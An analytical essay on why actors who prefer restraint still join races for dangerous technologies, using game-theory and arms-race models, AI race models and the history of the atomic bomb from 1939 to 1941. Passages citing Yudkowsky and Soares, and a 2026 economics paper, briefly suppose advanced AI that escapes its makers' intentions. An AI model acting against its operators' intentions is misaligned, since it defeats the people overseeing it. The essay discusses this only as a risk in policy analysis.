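# The "law of following-the-evil": why people who favour restraint join races for dangerous technologies

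## What the law says and what it assumes

The "law of following-the-evil" is the claim that a rival's work on a dangerous technology compels even people who would rather leave it alone to work on it too, or on defences against it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in England, urged Britain in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* to start producing an atomic bomb as soon as possible, even if it did not intend to attack anyone with it. They argued that no shelter would protect people against a German bomb, so the most effective reply would be the threat of a similar one.

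The law concerns people who favour restraint, which here means choosing to delay or forgo a technology one could develop. Frisch and Peierls fit this description reasonably well. They recommended building the bomb, but warned that the wind would spread radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.

The word "compels" covers both a prediction, that reluctant people do follow, and a justification, that they have good reason to. Either can be true without the other. One government may follow because it is wrong about its rival, while another may stay out despite having excellent reasons to follow.

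Searches in English and Chinese found no published text that uses the phrase "law of following-the-evil", so its origin is unknown. The idea itself is fairly common. Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major technological risks and the crisis of human safety"), wrote that competition can force states to develop a technology even to their own disadvantage. Hu Jiaqi, a Chinese writer who campaigns for limits on technology, told world leaders in an open letter, *Written on the 100th Anniversary of Birth of the Robot Concept*, that no country will give up developing science and technology while countries compete.

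The closest scholarly statement of the law is the "inventor's dilemma" that Stavrovsky (2021) described in *Равновесие Винера и технический прогресс* ("Wiener's equilibrium and technical progress"), in which two parties independently develop a potentially dangerous technology. He argued that both will probably carry on even if they see the danger and can reach an agreement, because their situation pushes them to. The law is a bolder claim, since it concerns someone who has not started and does not want to, while Stavrovsky's inventors are both already at work.

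### Who moves first

The law has two readings, which differ over what starts the process. On the compulsion reading, the rival pursues the technology first and the side that prefers restraint reacts. On the invitation reading, restraint itself prompts the rival to press ahead, because the rival sees that nobody else is pursuing the technology.

The invitation reading justifies building in many more cases than the compulsion reading, because it requires only that somebody might start if the field looked open, which is nearly always true. Under the compulsion reading, a government has no reason to build unless it has an actual rival, or at least a believable one. Frisch and Peierls argued from compulsion, but on slim evidence. They had no information that anyone else had thought of the bomb, but they reasoned that Germany could conceivably be building one because the relevant theory was all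 in print. They did not suggest that British restraint would encourage the Germans.

A formal model gives the invitation reading qualified support. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A pause by the leader makes catching up easier, so it might lead to the use it was meant to prevent. That last step is an inference from the paper's result, and the model deals with deploying a technology, whereas the law is mostly about researching one.

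A rival's behaviour after it learns that the other side has held back would distinguish the two readings in practice. If the rival speeds up, that favours the invitation reading. If it carries on as before, only the compulsion reading is consistent with that. If it stops too, that counts against both readings.

### What following consists of

Counter-research is research that a side begins because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is pursuing a dangerous technology. The side may try to match the rival, protect itself or keep up.

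Matching means building the same technology as the rival, to deter or outpace that rival. Frisch and Peierls, for example, wanted a bomb as a counter-threat.

Protection means building something that reduces the harm a rival's technology can do. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the early example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggressive war impractical. When Frisch and Peierls proposed the bomb, they also proposed detection squads in lead-plated cars to measure the radiation after an attack and keep people out of the danger zone.

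Keeping up means entering a field to avoid losing talent, money or prestige, when nobody's safety is under threat. For example, a government is keeping up if it pays for stem cell research because it fears its best biologists will emigrate.

An outsider often cannot tell which of these a laboratory is engaged in, if any, because so much of the work is dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves peaceful and harmful ends. In *Misuse of Science*, a background paper for the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, Atiyah, Benjamin and colleagues (2000) observed that the applications of science have on the whole benefited society but have also led to the means of destroying it. The bomb depended on methods for separating isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in mass) that nobody had yet applied to uranium. Frisch and Peierls credited the best of these methods to Klaus Clusius,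 a professor of physical chemistry in Munich, and suggested that his whereabouts might give a clue to what Germany was doing.

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) gives an example from biology, a 2002 paper that described how to synthesise poliovirus and led to concerns about bioterrorism. Such cases pose what the University of Oxford's *The Flipside of Scientific Freedom* calls the "dual-use dilemma", the problem of weighing freedom of inquiry against possible harmful use.

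Dual use matters to the law in three ways. It gives people innocent reasons to pursue a dangerous technology, which makes it more likely that someone will. It makes a rival's intentions hard to read, so a nervous government can be alarmed by an ordinary chemistry department. It also lets the follower describe its own programme as respectable.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for following runs like this:

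1. Someone will pursue the technology.
2. Our restraint will not change that.
3. Their sole possession of it is worse than shared possession.
4. Counter-research reduces the harm.
5. Counter-research does not speed up or provoke the rival enough to cancel that gain.

Therefore we must follow.

Premise 1 requires only one pursuer, so widespread abstention would not count against it. A technology that was within reach but that nobody pursued would count against it, as would a feared programme that turned out not to exist. *The Confusion Brought by Science and Technology* (Hu, 2018) repeats an unsourced estimate that nearly seventy countries have the technical and economic ability to develop nuclear weapons, and names nine that have them. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the countries that could build the bomb have not done so. This is consistent with premise 1, but it is a serious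 problem for the law as a prediction, because these countries have lived alongside nuclear powers for decades without following them. Some of them rely on an ally's weapons, so not all are clear counterexamples.

*AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) defends premise 2 bluntly. It considers whether all AI researchers could agree never to build the technology, and argues from nuclear history that a pledge would not have mattered. Germany and the United States did not cancel their programmes, and if some individuals did sabotage the work, plenty of others continued it. This is thin evidence, because two programmes that carried on through a world war cannot show what an agreement would have achieved in peacetime.

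Liu gives a better example. The United States barred a technique for producing "three-parent" babies, who inherit DNA from three people, so an American team carried it out in Mexico, and the first such child was born in 2016. One country's restraint moved the work without stopping it. Evidence that a rival stopped, slowed down or never started because others held back would weaken premise 2. People tend to state the premise in all-or-nothing terms, but slowing down counts, because restraint that delays a rival by five years is worth having if somebody uses the time to prepare. Premise 2 also needs rewording to fit the invitation reading, in which restraint changes the rival's behaviour for the worse. The version that fits both readings is that our restraint will not reduce the rival's effort.

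Premise 3 gives the argument much of its emotional force. *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing* retells a nightmare of Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of gene editing, in which a colleague asked her to explain the technology to someone who turned out to be Adolf Hitler. Nobody wants Hitler to be the only one who has it. But premise 3 compares "only they have it" with "both of us have it", and people can easily slip from that to "better us than them", a different and more comfortable comparison.

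The premise fails when the danger comes more from the technology than from who owns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection about AI in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, so it does not help for the good guys to be ahead. If they are right, a second builder only adds another chance of disaster. For any technology, accidents and thefts would also count against premise 3 if they increase with the number of holders.

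The form of counter-research matters most for premise 4. Frisch and Peierls believed that large-scale protection was impossible, so the only counter left was to match the weapon. They also argued that separating enough uranium would take several months even in the most favourable circumstances, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. The longer a counter takes to build, the weaker the evidence people have to act on, and the more likely they are to build against a threat that does not exist. A counter would be evidence against premise 4 if it arrived after the danger had passed, did not work, or did harm of its own, as when a pathogen escapes from the laboratory developing the vaccine.

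Frisch and Peierls saw the difficulty with premise 5 themselves. They thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet realised that isotope separation would make the bomb possible, and they asked for complete secrecy because any rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". So the counter-research might create the rival it was meant to counter. Secrecy is at best a partial answer, because a weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. The follower eventually has to reveal the weapon, which gives the rival a reason to follow too. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other side less safe. A rival programme that began or sped up in response to news of ours would count against premise 5.

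An invented example shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose that if we hold back, a rival has a 20% chance of getting the technology, and that its sole possession would cause 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 20 units. If following cuts the harm of the rival's possession to 60 units but our example raises its chance of success to 40%, the expected harm is 24 units, so holding back would be better. If our example raises the chance only to 30%, the expected harm is 18 units and following would be better. Premises 3 and 4 hold in both cases. The calculation also leaves out any harm we might do with the technology ourselves, which reluctant builders tend to count as zero.

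Protection fits these premises most easily. A vaccine can be worth having whether or not shared possession of the pathogen is better than sole possession, and it usually alarms a rival less than a weapon would. Keeping up hardly fits the argument. A country that enters a field to keep its biologists is not reducing any danger from the technology, so premise 4 is false in its case and it needs another justification.

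### Neighbouring ideas

The technological imperative is the idea that what can be made will be made. It requires only that the technology be feasible, not that there be a rival or that anyone be reluctant to build it. Liu quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, as saying that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them, whether or not they are useful. But Oppenheimer was talking about discovery, which is very different from manufacture. To connect the two, Liu adds that the more destructive a piece of knowledge is, the more pressure there is to apply it, since those who fall behind get beaten. That reason depends on a rival, so the argument is now the law of following-the-evil rather than the technological imperative.

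The imperative is false in its crude form. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. Such rules are weaker evidence against the law of following-the-evil, because a government policing its own companies is not dealing with a rival state.

Competitors in an ordinary arms race have a rival but are not reluctant to build the technology. In *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, Rogoff describes the United States repeatedly appearing to pull ahead of China and China quickly closing the gap. Each country may simply want the technology, since nothing in this description requires either to wish it did not exist.

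A reluctant follower would stop, or at least slow down, if its rival verifiably stopped, while a willing racer would be glad of the lead. The parties' own accounts are not much use in telling them apart, because a willing racer looks better if it claims it had no choice. How they acted when a rival dropped out, or turned out never to have been in the race, is much better evidence.

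## Why a side that prefers restraint may still build: the game models

Once a race is under way, a reluctant follower and a willing racer may do exactly the same things. Game theory distinguishes them by what they want. In a game, each side's best choice depends on what the other does, and a payoff is a number for how much a side values an outcome.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why states that are content with the status quo still arm against one another. He started from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay, they trap the stag and eat well, which is each hunter's favorite outcome. But a hunter who stays while another runs after a rabbit goes hungry. So a hunter who distrusts the others will chase a rabbit too, and voicing that distrust makes the others more likely to leave. This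 is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same.

Jervis thought cooperation was harder for states than for the hunters. A government cannot bind its successors, so a peaceful neighbour may turn hostile. States also face the security dilemma, which householders mostly escape because bars on a window worry only burglars. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. The dilemma gets worse when governments don't notice it. A government that believes everyone knows its arms are defensive will take a neighbour's objections as proof that the neighbour is aggressive.

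People can also overlook restraint altogether. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and favoured building. Jervis points out that the writer never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Premise 3 of the argument for following likewise omits the outcome in which nobody has the technology.

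Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. A rough measure is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If that amount is well under a dollar, the state can restore its safety with a small response that hardly alarms the rival.

The other variable is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell protective or civilian work from weapons work. Jervis wrote about weapons and military postures, but the same question arises about laboratories. The two variables combine into four situations:

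| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm like aggressors | A security dilemma, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, because governments believed that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. He placed most other periods in the top right-hand cell.

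When states can tell whether others are arming for attack or for defence, peaceful states can recognise each other and get advance warning of an aggressor. They can also agree to ban weapons useful for attack. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued at length over whether anyone could make this distinction. Jervis thought that some cases are clear but many are not. A fortress is clearly defensive because it cannot cross a border. Anti-aircraft weapons look just as defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

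If nuclear deterrence keeps two countries safe only because each could destroy the other's cities, a country that learns to shield its own cities could strike without fear of retaliation. Its rival therefore has reason to worry about some purely protective research, even when it understands exactly what the research is for.

### Trust and temptation in numbers

A small example shows how a side that prefers restraint can end up building. The payoffs are illustrative, and they are those of the side making the choice:

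| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **We build** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back yields an average of 3p, and building yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as building when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or p ≥ 1/2.

A side with these payoffs does favour restraint, because its best outcome is that nobody builds. It still builds if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so. If the rival has the same payoffs and the same doubts, both build and get 1 instead of 3, and each takes the other's programme as proof that it was right. The law is most plausible here, but the compulsion comes from a belief about the rival, which better evidence might change.

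The threshold depends on how bad it is to be the only side without the technology. If that outcome is worth −4 instead of 0, p must be at least 5/6. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If being the only side without the technology is worth 1, the same as when both sides build, then whatever the rival does, holding back is at least as good as building. Premise 3 is then false, and the reluctant side has no reason to follow.

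Suppose instead that the payoff of holding back while the rival builds is 0 again, and the payoff of building alone rises from 2 to 4. The expected payoff of building is then 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always one more than the 3p from holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual building. Trust no longer helps, because even a side certain of its rival's restraint would build to get 4 rather than 3.

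A government with these payoffs most wants to be the only one with the technology, so it is not reluctant in the sense the law requires. It would fail the test because it would keep building even if its rival verifiably stopped. The payoff of 4 might reflect fear more than greed, because a lead protects the government against a rival that changes its mind later. If so, a lasting way to check on the rival would lower that payoff. Still, people who call a race a prisoner's dilemma contradict themselves if they also say that nobody in it wants the technology.

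A side with the original payoffs may also face a rival with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The rival builds regardless, so p is 0. The first side then gets 1 from building and 0 from holding back, so it builds too. This case fits the compulsion reading best, and reassurance would not prevent it. The result still depends on the rival's sole possession being worse for the first side than shared possession.

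Repetition makes a prisoner's dilemma easier to escape, as Jervis notes. Suppose both sides hold back until one of them builds, and both build for good after that. The side that builds first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Neither side gains by building first if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. The arrangement works only if the other side detects cheating while it can still respond, so it suits slow programmes better than a sudden and decisive weapon.

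### When a rival mistakes protection for building

The result changes if the original payoffs, with building alone worth 2, also include an option of protective research. Suppose this research is worth 2.5 if the rival holds back and 1.5 if the rival builds. Its expected value is then 1.5 + p, where p is the probability that the rival holds back, which is always half a unit more than building. Pure restraint is now best only when 3p ≥ 1.5 + p, so p must be at least 3/4. A side that is 60% confident in its rival's restraint would have held back when its only alternative was a weapon, but it starts a programme when it can choose protective research.

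That may be harmless if the rival can see what the programme is. Suppose it can't, and its only options are to build or to hold back, with the original payoffs. It intended to hold back, but it sees our laboratory, mistakes it for a weapons laboratory, and concludes that it would get 0 from holding back and 1 from building. So it builds, and our payoff from protection is 1.5 instead of 2.5.

Let m be the chance that a rival which would otherwise have held back makes this mistake. Protection then has an expected payoff of 1.5 + p(1 − m), and restraint is at least as good when p ≥ 1.5/(2 + m). This threshold falls from 3/4 if the rival never makes the mistake to 1/2 if it always does, so the side should hold back in many more cases.

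A side can do harm by ignoring the possibility that its rival will misread its programme. At p = 0.6, it expects 2.1 from protection and 1.8 from restraint, so it goes ahead. If the rival is certain to misread the programme, the side gets only 1.5. Restraint would have been better, but the side will probably never find this out, because it will see its rival building and conclude that protection was wise.

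### The inventor's dilemma

Stavrovsky models his inventor's dilemma on the prisoner's dilemma. His two inventors are working on a military AI that would guarantee victory in any conflict, and neither can be sure that the other would honour an agreement to stop. Of the four possible outcomes, he calls the one in which both continue a "Wiener equilibrium", after Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote that if people like him refused to do such research, they would only hand it to the most irresponsible and mercenary engineers. Stavrovsky concludes that dangerous technologies are almost inevitable if they are feasible and valuable and somebody understands how to make them. He therefore recommends working to soften the consequences and giving up on prevention.

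Stavrovsky's conclusion depends on the payoffs of the four outcomes, but he doesn't assign any. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. With the payoffs above, both sides building is an equilibrium in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, because a side that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 1. But in the assurance game, both sides holding back is also an equilibrium. For continued work to be the only equilibrium, building alone must be worth more than mutual restraint, for example 4 instead of 3.

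One reason he gives to think so is that inventors want power, fame and wealth. His other reason, that they cannot fully trust each other, is weaker, because with the assurance payoffs they do not need full trust. They need p to be at least 1/2, or at least 5/6 if the payoff for being left behind is −4, which might be realistic against an unbeatable weapon.

Stavrovsky seems to have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in mind, because he thinks the outcome would hardly change if there were only one inventor. But a lone inventor with the assurance payoffs would get 3 for stopping and 2 for building, and so would stop. Only an inventor who wants the technology anyway would carry on, so the result is about inventors like that.

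He also observes that the work continues in three of the four outcomes, but this does not make it likely to continue. If both inventors independently had a 90% chance of stopping, at least one would continue only 19% of the time. His argument that agreement gets harder as the number of inventors grows is stronger. With seven rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is about 48%, just below the 1/2 that a reluctant side requires in the example.

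Stavrovsky argues that repeating the game would not make restraint work. If the inventors cooperate on the technology, he says, they become a single, more efficient inventor, and if they agree to abstain, they are back in the original dilemma. The second claim is doubtful, because they can keep or break an agreement to abstain every year, which makes the game a repeated one. His own example supplies a better argument, which is that nobody can punish a cheat who already has a weapon that guarantees victory.

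### Richardson's equations

The games so far offer a choice between building and not building. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, instead described how the size of two arsenals changes over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first side's level changes. The term ky is that side's reaction to its rival's arms, and k is the strength of the reaction. The term −ax represents cost and fatigue, which slow its buildup more as its arms increase. The constant g is the side's inclination to arm whatever the rival does. It is positive for a side with grievances or ambitions and negative for one that would rather not arm. In the second equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g for the other side.

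Arms levels settle if ab is greater than kl, meaning the two sides' costs together outweigh their reactions to each other. Suppose the sides are identical, with a cost coefficient of 2 and a grievance of 1. Each then settles at 1/(2 − k) units of arms, which is 1 unit if k is 1, 2 units if k is 1.5, and 10 units if k is 1.9. If k is 2 or more, both arsenals grow without limit. Arms levels can therefore be very high even when the race is stable.

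Jervis described the same condition in terms of attack and defence. When defence has the advantage, each side can answer an increase with a smaller increase of its own, so the reactions shrink and the race stops. He thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before the First World War well, because each side then raised its defence budget sharply in response to increases by the other.

A side that prefers restraint has a negative g. If g is −1 and the side has no arms, it begins to arm only when ky exceeds 1, so it tolerates a small rival programme but arms in response to a large one. Two such sides can stay at zero indefinitely, but a crisis can start a race between them even if their preferences don't change. Suppose each has a g of −1, a cost coefficient of 2 and a reaction coefficient of 3. If a crisis pushes both above 1 unit of arms, they race without limit, while from any equal level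 below 1 they fall back to zero.

The equations suit stockpiles better than research. In them, arms grow smoothly, but the step from no bomb to one matters far more than the step from a hundred to a hundred and one. Each side in the equations also reacts to what its rival actually has, while counter-research is often a reaction to a guess about the rival.

### Races in which haste causes the disaster

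In the models so far, the harm comes from the rival. Other models add a disaster that hurts everyone and becomes more likely when the competitors hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) designed the model in *Racing to the Precipice* for a race to build the first powerful AI, but meant it to apply to any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever finishes first.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than cutting safety does. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a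 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, then each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More enmity and more teams therefore mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

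| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's | 42% | 53% |

Information raises the risk because teams learn when cutting corners would help them win. A team that learns it is weak gives up safety to compensate, and a leader that learns its rival is close gives up safety to stay ahead. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, do neither, and this is always the safest case in the model. At lower enmity, though, it can be safer for teams to know every capability than to know only their own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything.

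A reluctant follower who enters a two-team race is the third team in the table, and raises the risk in every row without being any more reckless than the others. This added risk counts against following. However, an extra team can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues also gave their teams no option of staying out, so the model shows how much danger an entrant adds but not whether entering is worth it.

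Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), qualify the result about information. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities has opposing effects, depending on what states learn. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to take risks if they discover they are close. A state that overestimates its rival may also take risks that it would avoid with accurate information.

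Stafford and colleagues let the competitors learn as time passes. In each period, two states choose whether to wait or to deploy the technology. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. The main factors in the model are this trade-off between safety and performance, the gap between the two states' knowledge, and the enmity between them. Higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in the model.

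When enmity is high, a state that knows somewhat less than its rival but still has a decent chance of winning will gamble on a version of the technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance more safely. A close race can therefore be safer than a lopsided one, although a state that is hopelessly behind gives up and poses little danger.

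The leader may deploy early to end the race before a dangerous laggard causes a disaster. This comes closer to the law than any other behaviour in these models, because a state that would have waited takes a risk in response to what its rival might do. The leader no longer has this motive if a disaster would harm only the state that caused it.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one numerical example, enmity is fairly low and one state is a step behind the other. Both states always use the most powerful version of the technology if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Between about 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above that the leader waits too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could lead both states to deploy a version that neither had been using. This counts against premise 4 where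 the counter-research makes a dangerous technology safer, though a large enough improvement still reduces the overall risk.

### Race models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models of the race to build advanced AI differ greatly in how they treat a shared disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each side's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A side that pauses loses capability while its rival gains, so a pause always makes it less secure. But this formula has no term for a disaster, so the model cannot count avoiding one as a benefit of pausing. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that a rival's dominance is an immediate danger, while AI that escapes its makers' intentions is a possible future one. This is an assumption about how governments think, and the result depends on it.

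*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical sides that share the risk of catastrophe. Because the sides are identical, the model cannot represent one that wants restraint facing one that does not. It also assumes that their knowledge of safety improves at a fixed rate, regardless of how much they invest in it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. They find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden, which seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that ignorance is safest. This is probably because the teams in that paper choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how hard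 to race. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that the other is still going slowly.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that states must race. The preprint is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe whose harm can exceed the benefit of winning. Both states pause out of self-interest if they judge that harm to be great enough, but they race if they judge it to be small enough, especially when they are nearly level.

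Between these extremes, Roussel and colleagues found two other possibilities. One is an assurance game, in which both states would pause if each trusted the other to do the same. In the other, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This gives the invitation reading some support, since the leader's pause creates the laggard's opening. Pausing becomes easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

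Roussel and colleagues estimated the 15% from surveys of researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be built safely. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a similar choice between the benefits of moving first and the perceived risks, and expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration. In both models, the choice depends on how dangerous governments believe the technology to be, so a government that came to see it as more dangerous could move from racing to pausing without trusting its rival any more than before.

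## Acting on a belief about a rival: the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

In the game models, a side that prefers restraint builds if it thinks its rival is likely enough to build. The physicists who urged Britain and the United States to make an atomic bomb thought Germany was likely enough to make one. They were wrong, because Germany did some research but never attempted a full-scale bomb programme. How much their mistake counts against following a rival depends on when they could have discovered it.

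### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The first response to the danger was an attempt to keep knowledge from Germany. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazi persecution of Jews, began to think in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles from one atomic nucleus set off reactions in others. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

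In January 1939 Szilard, by then in the United States, learned that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Germany. A chain reaction would be possible if each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to cause further fissions. Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that they should keep this possibility secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard recalled in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

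Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February, saying that he might cable later if physicists in America agreed to withhold results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

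Two teams at Columbia had found the same thing and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay their papers. Fermi now thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, they would see the French results while the French could not see theirs, so Joliot-Curie would have to agree to withhold his too.

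At the end of March Szilard and another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a full plan to Paris. Laboratories would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until publication was clearly safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep the secret but drafted a letter asking his own institute to hold back.

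The French refused in the first week of April. Weart reports several reasons. They thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone then had in mind, one that needed tons of natural uranium. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. The group feared that if they held back and others published, they would lose credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They had also probably seen an American news release that wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, which suggested that the secret was already out.

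Credit and money are reasons for keeping up that have nothing to do with danger. The doubt about other laboratories is the distrust that makes restraint fail in an assurance game. That doubt arose partly by accident. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

A misunderstanding also helped to end the secrecy at Columbia. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois about the results, and the physicist had promised to keep quiet. Rabi discovered that the physicist knew and concluded that the results had leaked. George Pegram, the head of the physics department, therefore decided to publish.

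On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results prompted official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

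Szilard was therefore right about what publication would do, but his pact would probably have delayed a German programme rather than prevented one, since fission was a German discovery. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery in 1939, found that it was common knowledge that a bomb of enormous power had come closer.

### The case for an American and a British bomb

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that a chain reaction in a mixture of uranium and graphite looked promising. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner worried that Germany might get uranium from the Belgian Congo. At first they wanted only to warn the Belgian government, and they went to see Albert Einstein because he knew the Queen of the Belgians. An economist with access to the White House then advised Szilard to approach President Roosevelt instead, and offered to deliver a letter. Szilard drafted the letter,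 dated 2 August, and Einstein signed it. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, it warned of German research on nuclear weapons and urged an American counter-effort.

The American government responded slowly. Roosevelt received the letter in October and appointed a committee. At its first meeting, the army's representative said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale, not weapons, won wars. The committee promised $6,000, mainly for graphite. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

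Szilard's answer to the delay was to write a paper on how to make a chain reaction work and send it to the *Physical Review*, asking the editor to hold it. Einstein then told the White House, through the same economist, that the paper would appear unless somebody stopped it. So the leading advocate of secrecy was threatening to publish in order to get a programme started. Even then Roosevelt did not approve a full atomic programme until October 1941, according to the chronology in Belfield (2022), *Are you really in a race?*

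In 1939, only a handful of scientists in America, many of them refugees from Hitler and his allies, felt compelled to follow Germany in pursuing an atomic bomb. They spent two years trying to persuade the government that it was necessary.

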